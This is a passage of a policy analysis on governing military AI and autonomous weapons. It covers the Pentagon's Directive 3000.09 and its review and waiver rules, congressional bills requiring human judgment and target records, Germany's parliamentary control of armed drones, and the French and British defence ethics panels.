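- semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously;
- weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets (the Phalanx gun fits here);
- weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, on the same two conditions;
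- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, to equipment.

The less lethal weapons Riesen hopes for, such as a robot that stuns people instead of shooting them, would still need approval. Commanders also need approval to use an exempt weapon outside its exemption, for example to send a gun that defends a base out to hunt vehicles. A weapon that has passed review must be reviewed again if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. This partly addresses Assaad and Dorsey's concern about software that changes after its legal review, although someone has to decide which changes are substantial.

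The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need" if one of the four reviewing officials asks. The directive does not define urgent need or specify how long a waiver lasts. Since the 2026 defence act, the Pentagon has had to notify Congress of waivers, according to the entry *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

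### The dispute over the Pentagon's definitions

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that people read the directive too narrowly, as a rule about drones and missiles. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides when to strike may soon select and engage targets in the directive's sense. They would extend the definition to any "agent", whether it is inside a munition or is software that commands munitions. If a command program chooses 200 targets and sends a simple drone to each, every drone just flies to its assigned target, and an official who looked only at the drones would find nothing autonomous to review.

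This would close a gap, though it would not cover the Maven Smart System as the United States describes its current use, because a person still orders each strike. The Pentagon might get the same result without new wording, since its dictionary defines a weapon system as the weapon together with all related equipment, which could include the software that commands it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the definitions over rewriting them, but agrees that nobody can settle what "autonomous weapons" means.

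The word "intended" creates another difficulty. A manufacturer can build a drone that recognises and attacks tanks by itself, and the Pentagon can field it as semi-autonomous on the understanding that operators will always pick the target. The drone then skips senior review, although only an instruction or a software setting separates it from an autonomous weapon. The directive forbids commanders to change the use without approval, but they would be under a lot of pressure to break that rule in the middle of a battle, with the data link jammed and the autonomous function already on board.

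The military service or agency that owns the weapon makes the first decision about whether it needs review. It has to document its reasons for claiming an exemption, but the directive lets it choose whether to ask a Pentagon working group for advice.

### What speed and jam-resistance gain

People who argue from military advantage often conflate fast attacks with fast procurement. Maven shortens the time between finding a target and hitting it. The senior review takes place months or years before an attack, and no under secretary has to approve a shot at an incoming missile. The 1,000 strikes on the first day of the war with Iran therefore do not show that the review hinders American forces in combat. Any harm would come from weapons that arrive late or not at all.

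The usual evidence that autonomy helps drones resist jamming is the jump in Ukrainian hit rates with autonomous navigation. Much of that gain comes from terminal guidance, which steers the drone to its target after a pilot has picked it. The directive treats such a drone as semi-autonomous and exempts it from senior review, so American forces can get the best-documented benefit of autonomy without letting a weapon choose what to attack.

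Autonomous target selection would also help when a drone loses its link before the pilot has found a target. Bondar and Mande point out that hills, distance or the curve of the Earth can cut the link, as jamming can. They count three to six people in a typical strike with one small drone, including a pilot, someone watching the sensor and electronic warfare feeds, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides to attack. Software that let one person direct many drones would free most of them for other work. It would also keep people out of danger and reduce the need for rescues, which can be very large operations. After Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, the search for its two crew members involved 155 aircraft.

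These are good reasons to expect an advantage, but Bondar and Mande give no figures comparing drones that choose their own targets with drones whose pilots choose them. Their account of Russia, the rival that is supposed to be moving faster, is also hard to follow. They write that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia's V2U has come closest, but later they write that Russia is "already fielding fully autonomous systems" and learning from every engagement. Perhaps "fully autonomous" means something less than end-to-end autonomy in the second passage. They also report no hit rates for the V2U.

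Defenders can fairly answer that a country that waits for conclusive figures may not get them until it has lost a war. Bondar and Mande's remedy is to start experimenting now on American training ranges. The directive already allows this, because it does not require the pre-fielding approval for tests, exercises or experiments, and it requires the earlier approval only when a weapon is about to enter formal development.

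### Whether review has delayed or stopped a weapon

No public example exists of the senior review delaying or stopping a weapon. In 2019, seven years after the policy began, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or officials had waived it for those that did. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons when asked about this again in January 2023.

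Even if no review ever took place, the requirement could have led engineers to keep a person in the loop to avoid the paperwork. Supporters of the policy might count that as a success and critics of bureaucracy would count it as a lost capability, but neither side has produced an example.

NSPM-11 states that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy", but it does not mention a weapon held up by the directive. Slow approval is a problem elsewhere in the Pentagon. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo Hegseth issued in the autumn of 2026 is meant to shorten the historically lengthy process for buying and fielding weapons that shoot down drones. But the directive already exempts a supervised gun that defends a base against drones, so the delays to such weapons probably come from other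 procedures.

The same record weakens the case for citing the review as a safeguard. In 2023 the Department of Defense presented the review as an extra requirement on top of the extensive tests that every weapon must pass. If no weapon went through the review in its first seven years, it cannot have done much to make the weapons fielded in that time safe.

### What counts as appropriate judgment

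The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not define "appropriate". The US government defended this in 2018, arguing that no fixed level suits every weapon and situation. A gun that shoots at missiles over the open sea needs less human attention per shot than a drone over a town. American allies use similar language. Britain's 2024 rules call for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site.

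The law of war also depends on imprecise terms, such as "excessive" harm and "feasible" precautions. Over decades, published court rulings, military manuals and scholarship have clarified what those terms mean. But the Pentagon does not publish its senior reviews, so outsiders cannot learn what its officials have accepted as "appropriate" or whether they apply the word consistently.

Some of the directive's other requirements are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask for instructions. But the directive sets no upper limit on the time or the area. It also defines minimising failures as reducing them to "acceptable levels", without giving a number. An official could cite the same sentences to approve a weapon that hunts tanks for ten minutes over a desert and one that hunts them for a whole day over a suburb.

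### Reviewers inside the department

Everyone in the senior review works for the department that wants the weapon. Two of the four reviewing officials are responsible for developing and buying weapons. The working group that supports them may include only federal employees and serving members of the armed forces, which rules out an independent philosopher, a university engineer or a Red Cross representative.

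Insiders can also see classified test results, and they understand how a unit would use the weapon. Any one of the three reviewing officials can block a weapon unless the deputy secretary waives the review. Outside ethics boards seldom have comparable power. The three under secretaries are Senate-confirmed civilians, and the working group includes the Pentagon's lawyers and its operational testing office, although Hegseth has cut that office's staff.

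Still, these officials all answer to the defence secretary. If the secretary has announced that moving too slowly is the greater risk, as Hegseth did in January 2026, an under secretary who blocks a weapon is defying a superior. A commander or lawyer lower down has even less protection. The arrangement works best when the secretary wants to hear about problems and has not already decided.

### A policy that can change by memorandum

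A deputy defence secretary signed the current directive, and a successor can replace it without a vote in Congress. The law requires the defence secretary to tell the defence committees about a change within 30 days, but not to ask them first. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can also waive the senior review, if its powers are read literally.

Supporters see this flexibility as a strength. CCW members needed more than ten years to agree on a definition, while the Pentagon can correct a rule in weeks. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, reported the first version of the counter-drone guidance on 2 October, and the corrected copy appeared by 10 November. The autonomous weapons policy has also been stable, staying in place from the Obama administration through Trump's first term. When the Biden administration revised it in 2023,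 the Pentagon's Michael Horowitz told Breaking Defense that this was "not a major policy change". The Arms Control Association thought the revision was meant to ease approval by clarifying the process, but the requirement for senior approval remained.

NSPM-11, which Trump signed on 5 June 2026, could weaken that stability. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. The memorandum also rescinded the Biden administration's policy on AI in national security "and associated guidance".

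A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a hurried rewrite. He asked what the Pentagon would do to protect American troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or made commanders and operators less able to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that he also questioned whether anyone had analysed these dangers sufficiently. Safeguards protect a military's own troops as well as the other side's civilians, since a weapon that misidentifies its target can kill the soldiers who launched it.

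The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the January 2023 text is still the latest public one. A Senate committee has approved a bill that would put the directive into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Until Congress passes a law like this, the Pentagon's leaders can drop the senior review whenever they want.

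## The case for oversight by legislatures, civilian officials and courts

Supporters of civilian oversight argue that because armed forces kill in the name of the public that pays for them, people whom voters can remove, or whom elected leaders appoint, should decide how much of that killing to delegate to software. They add that a law, unlike Directive 3000.09, would bind every defence secretary until the legislature repealed it. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) made this argument to the armed services committees of both houses of Congress in its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

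The democratic argument is incomplete, because most of the people at risk from American weapons cannot vote in American elections. A family beside an Iranian radar station has to hope that American voters care about its safety or that somebody enforces the law of war. Supporters of civilian oversight can fairly reply that a colonel is no more accountable to that family than a senator is, and that public hearings at least give journalists and aid groups a chance to raise its case.

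### How closely civilians should watch officers

Samuel Huntington made the classic argument for giving officers autonomy in *The Soldier and the State* (1957). He saw them as professionals, like doctors, with expertise, a duty to society and a strong corporate identity. He argued that civilians should decide which wars to fight and why, and let officers decide how to fight them. In return, officers would stay out of politics and obey. Huntington called this "objective" control. He distrusted "subjective" control, in which one civilian group controls the armed forces by making them share its outlook.

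A decision to let a drone's software pick targets is partly a decision about how much danger a country will impose on foreign civilians to protect its own soldiers. Choosing a drone looks like a job for officers under Huntington's division of labour, and they know more than legislators about how it works, but they have no special expertise in making that trade-off.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, offered a theory that places less trust in officers in *Armed Servants* (2003). He compared civilians to an employer, and officers to an employee who knows more about the job. Officers can "work", meaning they do what the civilians would want, or "shirk", meaning they follow their own preferences, even if they do so diligently. Their choice depends on how much they gain by shirking, how likely they are to be caught and how severe the punishment would be. If nobody keeps records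 of how a weapon selected its targets, even a harsh penalty deters very little, because the chance of being caught is close to zero.

Feaver also held that civilians have a "right to be wrong". Officers should give frank advice, and they may well know better, but voters have not authorised them to overrule elected leaders. A legislature may therefore ban a useful weapon, and the armed forces must comply. The same principle allows elected leaders to remove a safeguard that most officers consider wise.

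AI weapons add another step of delegation, from the commander to the software. Nobody can punish software, so the incentives Feaver describes can affect only the people who buy, test and launch the weapons.

### Laws, money and reports

A statute has the broadest reach, since it can ban a weapon, or one use of it, for every unit and every future secretary. The limits on interrogating prisoners are a useful precedent. In 2005, after the abuse at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq, the Senate voted 90–9 to restrict military interrogators to the methods in the Army's manual. President George W. Bush had threatened a veto but signed the limits into law. He also issued a statement reserving his powers as commander in chief, which left some doubt about whether he would always obey the limits.

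Congress usually regulates the Pentagon through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) points out that it is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year. A president who dislikes one clause therefore has to veto the whole bill to block it. President Trump vetoed the fiscal 2021 bill, and both houses overrode him.

Legislators can also refuse to pay for a weapon, or withhold other money until officials cooperate. In 2025 members of Congress wanted unedited videos of US strikes on boats in the Caribbean. Under the fiscal 2026 defence bill, Hegseth's office could lose a quarter of its travel budget if it did not provide them, according to California Insider's *Here's What's in the $901 Billion Compromise Defense Authorization Bill*. This very small sum gave Congress leverage, though only after the strikes had taken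 place. The Washington Times (2025) reported in mid-December that Hegseth was due to give the video to the armed services committees that same day.

Mandatory reports make the other oversight tools usable, though they stop nothing by themselves. Over three years, Congress has built up rules requiring the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09, any waivers, and, annually until the end of 2029, which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. Each waiver notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon does not have to tell the committees if it extends a waiver beyond the estimate, so an "urgent" exemption could last for years without their knowledge.

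Reports can also arrive late. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would again withhold a quarter of the travel money for Hegseth's office, this time until Congress receives seven sets of documents and briefings, mostly about Asia. One of them is a progress report that was due on 31 December 2024. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees both chambers' bills as attempts to check the Pentagon's power over policy, and finds that the Senate's bill has especially many reporting requirements and travel restrictions.

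### Officials, inspectors and judges

Civilian officials inside the Pentagon can act fastest. A defense secretary can cancel a weapon within hours, and Deputy Secretary Ash Carter signed the first version of Directive 3000.09 in 2012 without waiting for Congress.

The Senate has some say over who these officials are, because it confirms the defence secretary, the under secretaries who review autonomous weapons, and four-star officers. Senators can reject a nominee or ask for promises in public, although a promise made at a hearing has no legal force. When Trump nominates a commander for the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which may be soon, senators could ask which attacks the nominee would let software decide.

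The Pentagon's inspector general can demand files, interview staff and report to Congress, but cannot stop a weapon or punish anyone. In December 2025 the office found that Hegseth had broken department rules by using his own phone to send details of planned strikes in Yemen, but he kept his job. The law also lets a defence secretary block an inspection that touches on sensitive operations, as long as he tells Congress. Inspectors general also have little job security. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's previous inspector general, along with more than a dozen from other agencies, in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

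American judges rarely examine military targeting. In 2010 a federal appeals court in Washington dismissed a suit by the owner of a medicine factory in Sudan that US missiles had destroyed in 1998. The judges held that the choice of targets was a political question for the president and Congress. The same court dismissed a case about a drone strike in Yemen in 2017. Judge Janice Rogers Brown agreed that precedent required this, but called congressional oversight "a joke—and a bad one at that" and asked who would check the president if judges did not.

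Israel's Supreme Court went further in 2006, ruling that it could review the army's policy of killing suspected militants. It required reliable information about each target, arrest instead of killing where feasible, and an independent investigation after each attack. A court could set similar conditions for AI targeting without ruling on an attack in progress. In the United States, judges are more useful to people with an ordinary legal grievance, such as a newspaper seeking documents or a company the Pentagon has penalised. Anthropic, for example, sued after it was penalised.

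### The rules the Senate committee approved

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the fiscal 2027 defence bill by 18 votes to 9. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes its AI rules as the committee's first attempt at regulation of this kind. The text of *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) and a summary by the Arms Control Association show six main requirements:

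- Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and monitor deployed AI weapons, and the design must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.
- Commanders or operators must have a way to intervene in an attack or end it, and to take manual control if an enemy jams or deceives the weapon.
- The Pentagon must keep records of target data, the weapon's decision logic and what its operators did, so that someone can review an attack afterwards.
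- The Pentagon's director of operational testing must ensure that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, with more testing after changes.
- The Pentagon must keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.
- The Pentagon may not use AI for the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The target records are probably the most valuable item. In Feaver's terms, they raise the chance of catching a commander or manufacturer who cuts corners. They would also let investigators work out whether an operator had a real opportunity to spot a mistake.

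But the committee qualified much of this. The rules on intervention and records apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and the intervention rule also applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could build a drone with no data link and then argue that its design leaves no room for intervention. The office in charge of the tests may also be too small for the job. The Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association.

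The bill is stricter than Directive 3000.09 in some ways and looser in others. It makes each approval expire after three years, so the Pentagon would have to re-examine even a weapon that nobody had changed. It also requires regular checks that operators can still identify targets by hand, and lets them report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal. But the directive requires three senior officials to agree before a weapon goes ahead, while the bill requires the approval of only one under secretary, or of someone else whom the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designates. The reviewer need only consult the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Pentagon could keep the three-way review, but the bill would not require it.

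It is unclear whether the review covers targeting software such as Maven. It applies to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as weapons, which should include such programs, but it exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and a Pentagon lawyer could argue that Maven is one of these. The committee also exempted terminal guidance, provided a person has picked the individual target and the drone does not have to choose between several.

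### Rival bills and what the committee left out

Most of the committee's text comes from the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced on 8 June. They acted after the Pentagon tried to "blacklist" AI companies that insisted on safeguards, according to Coons's office in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). Within days, the Republican majority added a revised version of the proposal to its draft.

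Some of the changes weakened the proposal. Coons and Reed had asked for "continuous and rigorous" human oversight, which became "appropriate" oversight. They wanted to require a warrant before the Pentagon could use AI to track people in the United States, but the committee removed that requirement. It also removed a clause on weapons that no operator continuously monitors. Under the clause, the defence secretary could have exempted such a weapon from the rules if he found it safer than the supervised alternatives and no defence committee objected within 30 days. That would have given a few legislators a say over individual weapons. A court might have struck the clause down, because the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions without passing a law.

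Other changes made the proposal stricter. The committee dropped a power to waive updated legal reviews during a conflict. It also added large parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a former Navy combat pilot, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam, including the phrase "ultimate human responsibility". In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) judged that Kelly's amendment would in effect override Trump's order of 5 June to update the directive and remove barriers to AI. Kelly still voted against the defense bill as a whole, objecting to its cost and to Trump's defiance of Congress over the war with Iran.

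Kelly's own bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026), would have barred the Pentagon from fielding an autonomous weapon until the test director certified it, and would have required retesting after any significant software update. Senator Adam Schiff's *HALO Act* (2026) would have required accountable individuals for each system. It would also have covered semi-autonomous weapons whose AI recommends or ranks targets, where a person is formally in charge but may rely heavily on the software. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed keeping AI out of choosing targets for nuclear weapons as well as deciding to launch them, but the committee did not adopt her proposal.

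In the House, two Democrats and a Republican introduced another bill in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require a person to make the final decision to use lethal force. For five years, the military would also have to check AI-generated targets by a method that does not use AI. Missile defence would be exempt. The bill itself, the *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), would also require the Pentagon to report how far these rules had prevented or delayed the use of force. Neither side of the argument over Directive 3000.09 has this evidence, which a legislature, unlike a researcher, can demand.

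The House version of the defence bill required less than the Senate committee's. It gave the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and required procedures to identify the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending each use of force.

### The December compromise

The two chambers have to agree on one text before the defence bill can become law. House negotiators had theirs, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), ready on 8 December. It authorises $1.15 trillion and omits a further $350 billion that the White House wanted, according to Carter (2026), in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*

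It is not yet confirmed that the compromise kept the Senate committee's rules on autonomous weapons. It does have sections on some related subjects, namely standards for autonomous defences against small drones, the autonomy of uncrewed ships, and the test director's deputies and annual reports. These are all in the parts on procurement and research, while the committee had placed its AI weapons rules much later in its bill. Basumallik and colleagues had warned in July that the final text might differ substantially from both drafts, and in late October the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, was still urging Congress to include strong rules. The June text is therefore good evidence of what a majority of one committee would accept, but it should not be cited as law.

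### Germany's armed drones

Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, has more direct control over its armed forces than Congress has. The constitutional court ruled in 1994 that the government needs the Bundestag's consent to send armed forces into combat abroad. The Bundestag's budget committee has also long voted on individual military purchases above €25 million, whereas Congress mostly approves weapons in large annual bills.

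The Bundestag used this power over the Heron TP, a remotely piloted Israeli drone. In 2018 it agreed to lease five without weapons, because the Social Democrats, the junior party in the governing coalition, wanted a separate debate about arming them. The defence ministry held that debate and asked for missiles to arm the drones in 2020. The Social Democrats said they needed more time, and the plan stalled. Parliament approved the missiles in April 2022, six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

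So a legislature can keep a weapon out of service for years by declining to pay for it, even when the armed forces already operate the aircraft. German officers had argued throughout that armed drones would protect their soldiers, and anyone who agrees with them will see the delay as harmful. The resistance also came from a governing party. Governing parties in a parliamentary system normally hold a majority, so a united coalition could have armed the drones much sooner.

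### Secrecy and thin expertise

Overseers can only act on what they know, and the Pentagon controls most of the information. Even a legal deadline may not produce much. Congress told the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on advanced AI by 1 April 2026, and three months later Basumallik and colleagues could find no public sign that it existed. Senator Jim Banks had written to Hegseth in March to ask for a briefing on it. Legislators who receive secret briefings cannot tell voters what they have learned, which weakens the democratic argument for oversight. Congress has partly addressed this in its rule on waivers, which requires the notice itself to be unclassified, with any secret details in an annex.

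Few legislators know much about machine learning, and Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Some of the results are visible in the Senate committee's text, which requires the Pentagon to sort weapons into two "levels of human judgment" but defines the levels by how dangerous a weapon's failure would be. It does not explain how much judgment each level requires. The same passage cites the wrong subsection for its exceptions. An under secretary's staff would probably have caught both mistakes.

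These are reasons to give Congress better technical staff and to have engineers comment on drafts, but they do not show that engineers should decide. Feaver's point about the right to be wrong applies here, since a legislator can set an acceptable rate of civilian deaths per strike without being able to write the recognition software, just as legislators set pollution limits without being chemists.

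### Slow lawmaking

The fiscal 2027 bill shows how long Congress can take. The Senate committee approved its draft in June. LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026) records that a motion on 14 July to begin debate in the full Senate received 50 votes to 46, short of the 60 it needed. By mid-October the House had passed its version, but the Senate's was still the committee's draft, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). The compromise text followed in December. In those six months, Ukraine could launch about 20,000 Hornets at the rate Janes reported.

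Congress sometimes adds to the delay by giving the Pentagon generous deadlines. The 2026 act requires a standard way of assessing the military's AI models, but not until June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major systems. By then it will probably have replaced many of the models it was using when the act passed. The act also counts a system as "major" only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. A targeting program with 40 users wouldn't count, though it could be far more dangerous than a popular program that drafts memos.

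Still, a legislature does not have to keep pace with each new model. A rule requiring weapons to keep target records would make as much sense for next year's software as for this year's. For rules that might become outdated, Basumallik and colleagues suggest an expiry date of one or two years, which would force Congress to review them. However, a divided Congress might let a good rule lapse.

### When the civilians want fewer limits

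Civilian oversight can also loosen the limits on AI weapons. Trump and Hegseth are civilians, one elected and the other confirmed by the Senate, and they have pushed harder for speed than many officers. Congress is not uniformly cautious either. The committee's text begins by making it Pentagon policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI "to the extent practicable". Coons and Reed wrote most of the safeguards, but in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026* (2026), a summary from Coons's office, they warn that failing to match China and Russia could cost the United States its military advantage.

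Civilian oversight may not restrain AI weapons, because under the democratic argument voters have the right to choose leaders who want more autonomous weapons. The argument is more persuasive as a case for dividing power among civilians, so that a secretary who wants to drop a safeguard needs the agreement of both houses of Congress. This protection is weaker when one party controls the White House and Congress, although in June 2026 a Republican majority accepted rules that two Democrats had written.

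A statute requiring that operators have a chance to intervene would also let a commander refuse an order to use a weapon that gave them none, because the order would be unlawful. If Hegseth waived the directive and gave that order today, the commander would have no obvious legal ground for refusing, since a secretary can waive his own department's policy.

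## The case for ethics boards

A military lawyer can tell a minister whether a weapon is legal, and a legislature can ban it, but neither has the job of asking whether the country ought to have a weapon that the law allows. Supporters of ethics boards want someone to ask this early, and they expect philosophers, doctors and engineers to notice things that officers and politicians miss.

The law of war leaves many moral questions open. On the usual reading, it lets soldiers kill enemy soldiers at almost any time, even those who pose no danger. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected accounts of soldiers who caught an enemy bathing or lighting a cigarette and did not want to shoot. A drone programmed to attack anyone in enemy uniform would kill the bather, and whoever launched it would have broken no law. Some people would see a moral loss in this and others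 would accept it as part of war, but a legal review under Article 36 would not cover the question.

Most ethics boards only advise, and the minister who accepts or rejects the advice still answers for the decision. That makes an unelected board acceptable in a democracy, although its lack of a mandate would be a serious objection if it could impose its opinion. Unfortunately, a board without that power is also easy to ignore.

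The argument for reviewing weapons early owes a lot to David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), which points out that a new technology is easy to change before anyone has seen its effects, but by the time they are clear, too many people depend on it to change it easily. Once a ministry has trained crews and signed contracts for a drone, few officials will want to hear that it was a mistake. A board can review the drone while it is still a proposal, though its members will then be partly guessing about what it will do.

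Unal and Richard argue that academics, engineers and civil society should share responsibility for precautions with states throughout a system's life. Appointing them to an ethics board is one way to do that. Their independence depends largely on who picks them and what they are allowed to see.

### France's Defence Ethics Committee

Florence Parly, then France's armed forces minister, created a standing defence ethics committee in July 2019. Under her order (French Ministry of the Armed Forces, *Arrêté ARM/SGA/DAJ/D2P/BDOD portant création du comité d'éthique de la défense*, 2019), the minister appoints all 18 members for three-year terms, renewable once. The chief of the defence staff and two senior officials propose eight of them. The chair cannot be a current member of the ministry's staff.

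Members may see any classified information they need, subject to the usual rules on secrecy, and the chair can open an inquiry without a request. But the committee may not consider questions directly linked to current operations, so it could not investigate a particular strike. It meets in private, and the minister decides whether to publish what it writes.

Parly asked the Defence Ethics Committee about autonomous weapons in January 2020 and received its *Opinion on the Integration of Autonomy into Lethal Weapon Systems* (2021) fifteen months later. Bernard Pêcheur, a retired senior member of France's highest administrative court, chaired the committee. The other members included a neurologist, a historian, an aerospace researcher, a bank president, two retired generals who had led the army or the armed forces, and several serving officers. No member came from a human rights or disarmament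 group.

The committee separated "lethal autonomous weapon systems" from "partially autonomous" ones. It counted a weapon as autonomous only if its software could change its own operating rules, particularly on what to attack, and go beyond the limits its commanders had set. It wanted France to refuse to use, manufacture or export such weapons. It argued that they would break the chain of command, that nobody could be sure they would comply with the law of war, and that they would offend the honour and dignity of French soldiers.

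A partially autonomous weapon can identify, classify and attack targets itself, as long as a commander has assessed the situation and set limits on time, area and conditions. The committee thought France might need these weapons, and attached 25 guidelines. For example:

- Only the chain of command may change the targets of a mission under way, or cancel it.
- One weapon may not give another a task outside the original limits without a commander's approval.
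- Designers should give people a way to take back control, such as an emergency shutdown.
- Staff should define the conditions under which a weapon may go on learning during a mission.

Many of these partially autonomous weapons are autonomous weapon systems under the definition most governments and campaigners use. If a French officer sent a drone to destroy any enemy tank it found in a ten-kilometre square over the next hour, the committee would call it partially autonomous and permit it under conditions. The weapons the committee refused did not yet exist, by France's own account at the time. Parly had already renounced them in 2019, when she promised that "Terminator will not parade on Bastille Day". In 2020, two members of the French parliament had proposed a broader definition, covering any weapon that chooses and engages a target without human intervention in a changing environment.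 If the committee had used that definition, it would have had to refuse weapons that armed forces wanted or explain why it permitted them.

The conditions had more influence than the refusal. Within months of the committee's advice to a minister, France (2021) proposed in a paper for the CCW talks that people should always define and validate the rules of engagement and a precise framework for each mission. It credited the committee's recommendations.

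The committee also left decision-support software out of its 2021 opinion, reasoning that it was not lethal in itself and raised separate questions. This was a large omission, given how much armed forces now rely on programs like Maven. The committee returned to the subject in the French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Opinion on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2025), which covers all military AI and gives more practical advice. It recommends that commanders be able to adjust the level of automation to suit the circumstances. It also recommends that soldiers learn to recognise when an AI function has degraded or an enemy has compromised it, and that they keep practising their jobs without it. The committee also wanted the ministry to define the responsibilities of everyone involved, including programmers and the people who label the training images.

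The committee's opinion on the "enhanced soldier" is a better example of early judgment, because it set limits before the armed forces had anything to lose by them. A member of the committee explained in War on the Rocks that it accepted non-invasive ways of improving a soldier's abilities and ruled out genetic engineering.

By December 2025 the committee had delivered seven opinions, and ministers had published all of them. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025), Pêcheur told a parliamentary committee that the next opinion would cover high-intensity war. He also said that Parly had created the ethics committee to explain ethical problems, offer the authorities options and help the armed forces stay superior while keeping their values, not to punish misconduct. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces' *Liste des membres du comité d’éthique de la défense* shows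 that 11 of the 18 members had served since 2020. Parly's order set a six-year limit, so the minister was due to replace most of the committee in early 2026.

### Britain's AI Ethics Advisory Panel

Britain's panel is much weaker on paper. The Responsible Technology Adoption Unit's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022) recounts that a government research unit had proposed the panel as a source of outside advice and scrutiny, alongside a set of ethical principles. But the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel Terms of Reference* (2020) made the ministry's top civil servant the chair and membership "by invitation only". Four other senior defence officials also sit on the panel.

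The ministry asks outside members for about two hours every quarter and sends them papers at least 48 hours before a meeting. They may comment on principles, policies and frameworks. Under the terms, they have no right to see secret files and no part in approving a weapon. They also may not reveal details of the discussions that the ministry has not made public.

The panel has a wider range of opinion than the French committee. Those who attended in December 2025 included an engineer from the arms manufacturer BAE Systems, two professors who work on ethics, and Richard Moyes, who helped found Article 36. That campaign group wants a treaty on autonomous weapons and popularised the phrase "meaningful human control".

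The panel's main recorded achievement is its contribution to the five ethical principles that the ministry published in 2022. These call for AI that is human-centred, reliable and understandable, with clear lines of responsibility and designers who have worked to reduce bias and harm. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's web page *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel*, the panel's expertise "underpinned" the principles. One of its members gave the House of Lords a more modest account in 2023, quoted in Drone Wars UK's *MoD’s AI ethics panel expert tells Lord’s Committee* (2023). She said that the ministry had so far given the panel drafts and asked for feedback, and that in an hour and a half "we did not even scratch the surface" of many issues. Both accounts can be true, since a good comment may improve a draft considerably, but the ministry decided which drafts the panel saw.

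In *Military AI* (2023), Drone Wars UK called the ministry's whole approach to these questions timid. It also noted that the ministry had introduced the panel as "an informal advisory board" without publishing its terms of reference.

Parliament did more than the panel itself to make the panel's work public. The terms of reference said that the ministry would not publish minutes. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2023) record that in September 2023, while a Lords committee was investigating AI in weapons, the ministry's second most senior civil servant told the panel that it now would. But the published minutes of the previous April's meeting contain rows of plus signs where officials apparently removed passages. The Lords committee reported that December and recommended that the panel also look at how the ministry applied its principles to AI weapons.

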